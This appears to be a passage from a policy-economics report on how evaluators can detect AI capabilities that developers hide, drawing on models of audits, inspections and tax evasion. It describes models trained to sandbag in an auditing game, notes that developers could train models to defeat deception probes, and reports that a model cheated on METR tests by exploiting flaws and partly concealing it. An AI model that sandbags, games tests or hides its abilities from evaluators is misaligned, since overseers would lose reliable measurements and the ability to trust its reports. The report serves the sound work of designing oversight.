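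The table also assumes that all the evaluators search in the same way. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a mathematical study of what evaluators can establish, shows that an additional observer sharpens an evaluation only if it can distinguish cases that none of the existing observers can. Ten institutes that ask a model the same questions have the same blind spots. An institute with a different method could find things that the others never would, which is a stronger reason to have several institutes than competition is.

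### Can better detection cancel itself out?

Distefano and Reito find that when everyone evades, a revenue-maximizing government halves the tax rate if detection becomes twice as efficient, just as it does if the penalty doubles. If the tax rate stayed the same, evaders would conceal more, because the same audit effort would be a greater threat to them. With the tax rate halved, both sides put in the same effort as before, so better detection brings the government no extra revenue.

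The result holds only if taxpayers are all alike and care only about average payoffs, and the government is free to adjust the tax. If the tax rate is stuck at its legal maximum, better detection raises revenue. If some taxpayers are always honest, better detection can lower the maximum revenue the government can collect. Honest taxpayers make a high tax rate attractive to the government, and at a high rate evaders respond to better detection with so much more concealment that the government collects less from them. The result also requires that everyone evades, and a large enough improvement in detection can end that.

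The cancellation doesn't carry over to AI oversight, where the closest thing to the tax is $G$, the burden of safeguards, delays and lost sales on a developer that discloses a capability. An authority could lighten this burden as detection improved, but better tests would give it no reason to weaken safeguards that exist to prevent harm. Lighter duties would not restore the old level of effort either, because once all developers hide, their efforts and the evaluator's depend on the stakes and the prices but not on $G$.

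However, a developer that sets its own thresholds may be able to offset better detection. OpenAI, for example, wrote the framework under which it classified Astra. Such a developer could respond to better tests by raising its thresholds, so that an ability the evaluator finds no longer counts as dangerous. Better detection is probably worth more when someone other than the developer sets the thresholds.

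### When cheaper checks leave everyone worse informed

A company may publish less about its product when its audience can check the product more cheaply. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (Lukyanov and Safaryan, 2026) studies a sender that wants an audience to accept something that is either good or bad. The sender decides in advance how informative a public test to run, and more informative tests cost more. Each audience member sees the result and can then pay to learn the truth.

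This example meets their conditions (own calculation). A product has a 20 percent chance of being good, and people accept it if they think the chance is at least one half. The sender's test passes every good product and a quarter of the bad ones, so a product that passes is as likely to be good as bad. After a pass, 60 percent of the audience find it worthwhile to check, and they accept only if the product is good, which is half the time. The other 40 percent accept without checking, so on average 70 percent of the audience accept a product that passes. Products pass 40 percent of the time, so the test is worth $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$ to the sender. Subtracting its cost of 0.15 leaves 0.13.

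Then checking gets cheaper, and everyone checks after a pass. Half of them find a bad product, so the test is now worth only $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, which leaves the sender 0.05. Without a test, 40 percent of the audience would check on their own, and a fifth of those would find a good product and accept it. That gives the sender 0.08 at no cost, which is more than 0.05, so it drops the test.

| | Expensive checks | Cheap checks |
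|---|---|---|
| Does the sender run the test? | Yes | No |
| Average share of the audience that checks | 24% | 40% |
| Average share that learns the truth | 84% | 40% |
| Sender's payoff | 0.13 | 0.08 |

People check more often but know less, because the public test no longer shows all of them when a product is certainly bad. They lose more from their mistakes than they save on checking, so the sender and the audience are both worse off.

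Lukyanov and Safaryan prove this for a limited range of conditions. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the product is good, which must be below one half. The sender's test costs $\kappa$ times the variance of the beliefs it produces, and the cost of checking varies evenly across people from 0 to $1/r$, so a higher $r$ means cheaper checks. Everyone must need nearly the same degree of confidence, close to one half, before accepting. The result then holds when

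$$2 < \kappa < 4(1-\pi), \qquad 4\pi < r < 4-\kappa$$

at the start, and $r$ rises to 2 or just below it. The example uses $\pi = 0.2$, $\kappa = 2.5$ and an initial $r$ of 1.2. In words, public testing has to be fairly expensive for the sender, and private checks have to become very cheap.

Outside this range, cheaper checks can have the opposite effect. If public testing is cheap and people already check a lot, the sender makes its test stricter so that fewer checks overturn a pass. Letting people share their findings can also make the sender disclose more in some cases where cheaper checks would make it disclose less.

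A developer that publishes expensive safety tests to win over customers resembles the sender. If outside evaluators could cheaply find out the same things, the developer might stop publishing. The model has no concealment, though, and every check in it reveals the truth, while AI audits are far less reliable. A legal duty to publish would also prevent the loss, because the developer could not withdraw its tests.

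### A game of hide and seek with five models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well investigators can find a hidden ability. The researchers, from AISI, the safety research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five language models and trained only two of them to score below their true ability on certain tests. It also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-answer.

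The other team had to decide which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science, noughts and crosses, and hacking puzzles. The team could examine each model's internals and compare the model with a weaker one they knew to be harmless. They were not allowed to train the models for the first 160 hours, but could for the final 80. The table gives the probability they assigned to each model sandbagging.

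| Model | What it was | After 160 hours without training | After 80 more hours with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

They classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so tossing a coin for each model would have done better on average. The percentages probably overstate how sure they were, because to win they had to put every sandbagging model at 90 percent or more and every harmless one at 50 percent or less.

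Behavioural tests misled the investigators the most. The investigators read transcripts, used AI agents to look for suspicious mistakes, and tried many different instructions to see whether a model's score would jump. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, and in the first phase they recommended deploying only Cedar. New instructions raised the scores of some harmless models more than Cedar's. Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model, padded to look bigger. The investigators expected a bigger model to be more capable, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of sandbagging.

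Internal probes worked better. A probe is a simple statistical detector that reads a model's activations, here for signs of deception. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores on many tests, but the investigators did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. They had some reason for doubt, because double negatives caused false alarms in Baobab and Oak. Even with hindsight, the probes showed no more deception in Oak when it was sandbagging than when it was not.

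The most effective method was to train a model on one correct solution to a problem from the test. This raised Cedar's scores so much that the investigators caught it. They ran out of time to try the method on the hacking puzzles, where it would have exposed Oak. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that it raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 percentage points. The training had to match the test, since training Oak on tests where it was already doing its best did not raise its hacking score.

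Training also caused false alarms, because a harmless model can have room to improve. It raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator that only wants to know how dangerous a model is can train it and use the higher score, without deciding whether anyone cheated. That score may be enough to trigger safeguards, but a penalty for deception requires proof that the developer hid the ability on purpose, which a jump in the score doesn't provide.

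In an earlier trial game, the team preparing the models made only a token effort to hide anything. In 40 hours of work, the investigators caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. They spent six times as long on the real game and did worse. This fits the contest assumption that the result depends on both sides' efforts, although one comparison between different sets of models is weak evidence.

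The game's results can't be used to estimate $P$. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, point out in a commentary that ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate. The models may have been unrealistically hard to catch, because their makers trained them directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about it where an investigator could read it. They may also have been unrealistically easy to correct, because a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist training. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and every test had clear right answers, unlike much of the research work that evaluators worry about.

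The first of these limits matters less when a developer conceals something deliberately, since a dishonest developer could train a model directly too. The developer could also train the model to defeat the probes, which the game's rules prohibited. But real evaluators might compare a model with its earlier versions, which the investigators in the game could not do.

Mahran shows that an evaluator who sees only a model's behaviour can never prove that the model lacks an ability without assuming that it is cooperating, however much effort the evaluator makes.

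### When the tests run out

Detection capacity can also shrink even when a developer conceals nothing. METR measures AI models by their 50 percent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

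A month later, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, OpenAI had given METR access to the model before release, including to its raw written reasoning. But the model often cheated, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
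| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It had estimated a horizon of 162 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For Sol, the top of the range is almost 900 times the bottom when the cheating is left out.

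The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports, however, that the model exploited flaws in the test set-up, obtained answers it was not meant to see and made some attempt to conceal what it had done. This is the reverse of sandbagging, since cheating makes a model look more capable. The cheating still made the model's true ability harder to measure, and nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI wanted that.

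In the contest, a test that has become too easy has the same effect as a higher $c_a$, because the evaluator needs more effort to learn the same amount. Doubling $c_a$ in the main example would lower the detection probability from 33 to 20 percent, even if concealment became no easier. Evaluation probably takes increasing effort for this reason alone. A test for a model that can do weeks of work needs tasks that take people weeks, and someone has to write them, check them and measure how long people take. Evaluators may therefore have to keep expanding their capacity just to detect as much as they did before.

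### Will evaluators use the capacity they have?

An auditor with good instruments may still prefer not to report their readings. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. The experiment changed this arrangement for some of the plants so that auditors had a reason to report accurately.

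Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Duflo and colleagues found that, with the new incentives, auditors reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limit. Most importantly here, the plants then reduced their pollution, which shows that honest audits changed the plants' behavior as well as the reports.

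More accurate instruments would have done little for the old system, because the auditors' pay gave them a reason to ignore bad readings. In the contest, financial ties like this reduce $V_a$, the evaluator's gain from a discovery, and that reduction can cancel the benefit of better tools. If the auditor would lose its next contract by finding something, $V_a$ may even be negative, in which case no tool would help.

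AI evaluators often depend on developers in similar ways. Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's evaluation. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published account. Neither fact shows that anyone softened a finding. A pollution audit is also easier to check than an AI audit, because someone can measure a chimney's emissions again.

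Paying auditors for each problem they find can fail as a remedy. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which each auditor first decides whether to invest in good methods. AI companies see this decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. In the main example, a good auditor detects unsafe development 60 percent of the time and a poor one never does, and being good costs an auditor 1 unit more than any extra income it brings from clients.

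Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company that an auditor catches. Companies behave safely whenever they face a good auditor, so a good auditor catches nobody and loses 1. A poor auditor also catches nobody but loses nothing, so auditors stop investing and companies go back to being unsafe. Raising the bounty doesn't help, because a good auditor would still have nobody to catch.

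Bova recommends "vigilant" incentives instead. The government pays every auditor 1.2 and takes the money back only if it learns that the auditor missed an unsafe company. A good auditor now earns 0.2, because companies behave safely under its eye. A poor auditor faces unsafe companies, misses them and ends up with nothing. In general, the payment $g$ has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{r_l - r_h}{1 - p_l^2},$$

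where $r_l$ and $r_h$ are the profits of poor and good auditors without the payment, and $p_l$ is the chance that a poor auditor detects unsafe behaviour. With $p_l = 0$, the payment must exceed 1. If poor auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.33, because they would sometimes keep the money (own calculation).

Bova also simulates 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy whoever is doing better. Bounties have almost no effect on them. With vigilant incentives, many auditors invest in good methods, but some become complacent once companies behave. These incentives can also slow down companies whose products carry little risk, which Bova calls overregulation.

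The scheme relies on the government to discover auditors' mistakes, and Bova stresses that the government needs a strong capacity of its own to monitor the market. This is a weakness when developers can hide capabilities, because a well-hidden one may never be discovered, and a careless auditor could then keep its fee. Planting known capabilities in test versions of models would reveal some of these mistakes.

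The other weakness is that an auditor loses money for missing something but not for raising a false alarm. Auditors may then protect their fees most safely by flagging every doubtful AI model, as the investigators in the sandbagging game nearly did. This problem cannot arise in Bova's model, which has no false alarms. In practice, the government would also have to plant AI models with nothing to hide and reduce the fee of any auditor that flagged them.

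## What changes when audits are repeated?

An evaluator will usually test the same developer many times, because each new model needs a new assessment. What the two sides learn in one audit affects the next. The developer sees the questions the evaluator asked its model and can train the next model to fail them. The evaluator learns which tests worked and where a model behaved oddly, so it knows where to look next time. A developer can also keep using and improving a method of concealment, as Volkswagen did for years with its emissions-cheating software, and an evaluator can reuse a set of tasks or a probe.

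The outcome of the contest depends only on the ratio between the resources the evaluator needs to audit and those the developer needs to conceal, so repeating audits changes the outcome when one side learns faster than the other.

An evaluator that keeps a copy of each model it tests can also retest those models later with new methods. A developer can't design its concealment to defeat a method that nobody has invented yet. In the contest, the chance of later exposure deters hiding in the same way as evidence that the developer can't alter. It would deter less if the developer expected to have little left to lose by then, and the exposure would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

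### Should an evaluator publish its tests?

Suppose an evaluator has used a new test in one round of audits and must decide whether to publish it before the next. Concealment costs 2 per unit and audit effort costs 1. If the evaluator keeps the test secret and nobody learns anything from the first round, the second round has the same result as the first.

If the evaluator publishes the test, developers can train their models against it. Suppose this halves the price of concealment. Other evaluators can also use the test instead of inventing their own, which lowers the price of audit effort. The table shows second-round results for different reductions in the price of audit effort (own calculation).

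| Before the second round | $c_e$ | $c_a$ | Hiding rate | Total spending, $W$ | Share of all developers that hide and escape detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test stays secret | 2 | 1 | 50% | 12 | 15% |
| Published, no saving for evaluators | 1 | 1 | 100% | 22.2 | 33% |
| Published, auditing a quarter cheaper | 1 | 0.75 | 100% | 24 | 30% |
| Published, auditing half as expensive | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 12 | 15% |
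| Published, auditing three quarters cheaper | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 4.8 | 6% |

Publishing a test helps expose hidden capabilities only if it reduces the resources needed for auditing by a larger proportion than those needed for concealment. A test that many evaluators can run immediately might meet this condition, but one that works only because developers don't expect it would not.

Publication also benefits the public in ways the contest leaves out. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a published test, readers can judge how much a clean result means, and an honest developer can check its own model before release. If evaluators saved nothing, publication would add about 10 to total spending per developer and let another 18 developers in every 100 hide successfully. If each hidden capability did harm worth 100, the public benefits would have to be worth about 29 per developer to offset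 both the spending and the harm.

The table overstates the case for secrecy, because a developer that has been through an audit can read the questions in its own records. Publishing the questions mainly reveals them to developers the evaluator has not yet tested. An evaluator could publish each test once a replacement is ready, or describe the kind of test it uses and keep the individual questions private.

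### Choosing the questions at random

A developer that can't predict an evaluator's questions has to prepare for all of them. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects a developer that wants a high score. In the paper, the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know of others. If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to train for anything else.

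Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its set secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer then does best by training for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks that task is to be in the set. It may even train for tasks the evaluator has never heard of, because it doesn't know which tasks the evaluator knows about.

Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is then at most

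$$4B \times D,$$

where $B$ is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any task. $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's guesses about the test differ from what matters to society. The method therefore works best with a developer that is well informed and thinks the evaluator is too. If the developer guesses that the test will be entirely in English, it has no reason to train for other languages.

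Each round gives away some of the secret. Suppose the developer's guesses match society's needs at first, and the evaluator draws $k$ tasks per round from the same limited source. After $t$ rounds, the upper limit on the loss is

$$4B \times \frac{kt}{kt+N},$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and 10 drawn each round, the fraction is 20 percent after 10 rounds and 50 percent after 40 (own calculation). Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak, but makes each score depend more on luck. The better remedy is to keep adding tasks from neglected areas, which the evaluator can find through user complaints, incident reports and reviews of what its tests cover.

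The limits above are mathematical results, so Truong and colleagues ran a simulation to see how large the effects might be. It used 400 tasks that draw on eight skills, and an evaluator that knows about four of the skills. They derived the tasks from 48 AI models' answers to a standard question set, but no real developer took part. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never corrected its tests, but rose at first and then fell if it did. The worst combination was revealing many tasks per round and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

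Truong and colleagues do not analyse developers that hide a capability and therefore want a low score. Similar reasoning suggests that such a developer would have to make its model fail every dangerous task that might come up, instead of a few familiar ones. That would take more work and might make the model less useful to paying customers, so random questions should make concealment harder until the developer has seen enough rounds to predict them. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that private tests also make it harder for the public to hold evaluators to account.

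### Does it help to arrive unannounced?

Restaurant inspectors in Los Angeles County don't announce their visits, but when they inspect several kitchens in the same hotel, food court or grocery store on one day, the later kitchens may hear that they are coming. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, compared how 1,913 establishments did on such days with how they did when they were the only ones inspected in their building.

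Across 9,545 inspections, the surprise visits found 7.75 percent more violations and 16.3 percent more of the most serious kind. The absolute differences are modest, with the average rising from about 3.6 to 3.9 violations per inspection and inspectors finding one additional serious violation in every 36 visits (own calculation). But Makofske notes that these figures understate the effect, because the first kitchen inspected on a shared day gets no warning either. The later kitchens also have very little time to prepare, whereas AI developers usually know about an audit well in advance.

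Regulators in other industries are moving towards surprise inspections. In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration said it would carry out more unannounced inspections of foreign factories that make food and medicine for Americans, according to AGG's *Surprise, Surprise*.

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what happens when everyone knows the audit dates in advance. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to decide whether counties meet the legal limits on airborne particles. Between 2001 and 2013, 42 percent of these monitors ran only one day in six, on dates the EPA published before the year began. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to check the air on the other five days.

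Particle pollution around these monitors was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays. The gap was over 7 percent in counties where recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero where the air had been clean. It disappeared when a monitor was retired, and Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. If AI developers behave the same way, evaluators should expect the most gaming on models close to a threshold, and an average over all models would hide it.

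Local governments may have helped. On days when the monitors were running, those in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. The EPA judges whole counties, so local governments and factories both lose when a county fails.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found an average gap of about 9 percent between pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at sites that monitored one day in three. Some sites had dirtier air on unmonitored days, and 18 percent of those went from meeting the standards to failing them once the gap was taken into account. The analysis did not prove that anyone at a particular site had cheated. The EPA agreed to give the monitoring timetable only to the agencies that run the monitors and to their laboratories.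 This keeps it from factories, but not from the local authorities whose warnings Zou found suspicious.

### Why random dates work

Suppose an authority can carry out two audits a year. A developer gains 10 for each month it switches off an expensive safeguard, but loses 100 if it is audited that month. If the authority publishes the dates, the developer keeps the safeguard on for those two months and gains 100 by switching it off in the other ten. If every month instead has a one-in-six chance of an audit, the authority still carries out two a year on average. But for each month with the safeguard off, the developer would gain 10 and lose an average of 16.7, so it leaves the safeguard on (own calculation).

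The chance of an audit has to be the same each month, whatever happened before. If the authority always stopped after two audits in a year, a developer that had already had both would face no more that year. A random timetable is harder to run than a regular one, which is why the EPA chose a regular one.

Surprise audit dates work against concealment that a developer can switch on and off, such as changing the safeguards or the version of the model that it gives the evaluator. They don't help when the developer has trained the model to fail certain questions, because the model fails them every day, so the evaluator needs to ask questions that the developer didn't expect.

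### What if the monitoring never stops?

Continuous monitoring leaves no unmonitored days to exploit, and it may cost less than expected. According to EPA figures that Zou cites, a monitoring site costs about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day. Each day of monitoring therefore costs about two thirds less on the daily schedule (own calculation). *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* notes that the US Department of Agriculture already monitors meat-packing plants continuously but inspects other food plants only occasionally.

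Someone can still turn the monitor off. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that pollution was about 4 percent higher on average when monitors that should have run every day were offline. It warned that local agencies could switch monitors off when they expect bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a statistical method for detecting such shutdowns.

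A company that reports its own results has further ways to mislead an auditor. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a company that reports a percentage in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks some of the reports against the truth and flags any difference too large to be sampling error. When the company cheats, it usually overstates the figure by five percentage points.

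When the auditor checks four of twelve rounds and the company knows which ones, the company reports honestly in those four, overstates the figure in the other eight and is never caught. This happens even if the auditor chose the rounds at random. When the auditor chooses at random and keeps the choice secret, it catches the company in all 30 simulated runs. A company that always overstates gets through 1.3 rounds on average before an audit catches it, compared with 2.1 for a company that guesses which rounds will be audited and reports honestly in those.

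The company can also offer weaker evidence. If it bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin for sampling error widens from 3.1 to 9.8 percentage points, so an overstatement of five points passes. Burnat and Davidson prove that this can work even if the auditor checks every round. Requiring a minimum sample size stops it at the first audit, but also flags an honest company that has few cases to report.

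Another auditor checked every later round once it saw a suspicious gap. Against a company that always overstated, this halved unaudited misreporting compared with checking every third round. But a company that knew the dates of the regular checks reported honestly on those dates and never aroused suspicion.

All of these results except the short proof come from simulation. The simulated company follows a fixed script and faces no costs or penalties, so the results show which tricks defeat which audits, but not which tricks a real company would choose. The results suggest that constant access isn't enough for AI evaluators working inside a company unless they also decide how much evidence they need and who selects it.

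### The best schedule against evasion

Choosing audit dates well may not be enough if the organisation can make the audits useless. Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024), in *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, work out what an authority should do in that case. In their model, an organisation discovers, at an unpredictable time, a problem that harms others until someone fixes it. It can report the problem, fix it quietly, wait, or pay an amount $h$ for evasion, as Volkswagen did when it developed its software. An audit always finds an unreported problem unless the organisation evades the audit, and in the simplest version of the model evasion never fails.

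The authority can't see the problem or the evasion. It controls three things:

- when to audit, on fixed or random dates
- the fine for a problem that an audit finds, up to a maximum $F$
- how much an organisation that reports a problem must contribute to fixing it, with the authority paying the rest

It commits to all three in advance. Wang and colleagues show that it does best by ensuring that reporting immediately is always the organisation's cheapest option. It sets the maximum fine but never collects it.

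The best policy runs in cycles. After an audit that finds nothing, the authority carries out no audits for a fixed time. During this time the contribution starts low and rises at the rate of interest, so an organisation gains nothing by delaying its report. The contribution can't rise above $h$, because evasion would then be cheaper. Once it reaches $h$, it stays there, and the authority audits at a random moment, at an average rate of

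$$\frac{\theta h}{F-h}$$

audits per unit of time, where $\theta$ is the rate of interest. The cycle then starts again.

The timing of audits has to be random because the contribution is limited. While the contribution stays at $h$, an organisation that waits saves $\theta h$ in interest per unit of time. The authority offsets this saving with a constant risk of audit, since an organisation that is caught pays $F-h$ more than one that reports. If the authority announced a date instead, the organisation could safely wait until the day before and then report or evade.

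The next table applies the formulas to an example with $F = 10$, an audit cost of 2, a repair cost of 7 and an interest rate of 1 per period. Problems arise at an average rate of 0.2 per period. Spending and cost are expected totals, with later amounts discounted (own calculation).

| Cost of evasion, $h$ | Contribution if the organisation reports | Time without audits | Average wait after that | Audit spending | Authority's net cost |
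|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | rises from 1.4 to 5 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 | rises from 0.9 to 2.5 | 1.06 | 3 | 0.13 | 1.02 |

When evasion gets cheaper, the authority audits less and spends less on audits. It also makes honesty cheaper by paying a larger share of the repairs, so its net cost still rises. In the contest with committed auditing, the auditor can't do this, and cheaper concealment always requires more auditing work.

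When evasion works only some of the time, fixed audit dates are best only if repairs cost at least as much as the organisation can pay and evasion is expensive enough relative to how often it works. Wang and colleagues could not find the best policy for evasion that is cheap but unreliable, so they looked for the best one within a simpler class. That policy again uses random audits. In their numerical examples, as evasion gets less reliable, audits first become more frequent and then less frequent.

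Applied to AI, the policy would have an authority help pay for safeguards when a developer promptly reports a dangerous capability, with the most generous help just after an audit. Voters might dislike subsidising a wealthy company. The model also leaves out learning, since evasion costs the same however many audits the organisation has been through, and it assumes that the authority keeps auditing even though it never finds anything.

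### Can reputation replace a binding promise?

An authority that can't bind itself by law may still keep its promise to audit if breaking that promise would ruin its reputation. Suppose it pays for the audits and suffers harm of 100 from each capability that stays hidden. While developers trust it, they all disclose, so it suffers no harm and pays only for the audits. If they learned it had skipped audits, every later round would be like the contest without commitment.

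In the next table, the authority gives each round 90 percent of the weight of the previous round. The last column shows the probability of discovery above which the authority loses more than it saves by skipping its audits (own calculation).

| Price of concealment, $c_e$ | Authority's cost per round with trust | Cost per round without trust | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 21 | 3% |
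| 0.5 | 16 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 32 | 49 | 20% |
| 0.125 | 64 | 50 | no chance is high enough |

An evaluator's reputation for auditing works well when concealment is difficult, because the audits take few resources and the trust is valuable. As concealment gets easier, the audits eventually take more resources than the trust is worth. Publishing test methods can make concealment easier, and so weaken both the evaluator's tests and its reputation for auditing.

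Developers also need a way to check whether the evaluator is keeping its promise. Each developer may notice how thoroughly the evaluator examined its own model, but it can't see how thoroughly the evaluator examined others. An evaluator could publish how many hours it spent on each developer and what kinds of tests it ran, even when it found nothing. This would tell developers much less about how to avoid detection than publishing the tests themselves would.

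The record has to include developers that the evaluator trusts. If a few clean audits led to lighter scrutiny, a dishonest developer could behave well until scrutiny eased and then start hiding things. The opportunistic agencies in Ablyatifov and Lukyanov's model benefit from a good reputation in this way.

Concern for its reputation can fail to keep an institute auditing, even when everyone can see the audits. An institute whose funding ends on a known date has no reputation to protect in the last round, so it has no reason to audit trusted developers then. Developers expect this and hide their capabilities in that round whatever the institute did before. The institute therefore has no reason to audit in the round before that either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. This reasoning may not hold if developers think the institute might audit out of conviction. The institute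 then has a reason to maintain that belief by auditing until near the end, even if the belief is false.

If an evaluator needs developers' permission to run audits, a reputation for strictness may deter developers from hiding things, but it may also stop them from inviting the evaluator back. Legal access rights would remove this conflict.

Repeated contact also gives the two sides time to make a deal, which was Bianco's objection to games played once between strangers. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities and the firms that operate their pollution monitors, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city signs related contracts with its assigned firm. The title reflects the suspicion that the contracts buy favourable readings. An authority could make such deals harder by changing the evaluator every few years, but each new evaluator would have to learn where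 to look and would at first have no reputation with the developer.
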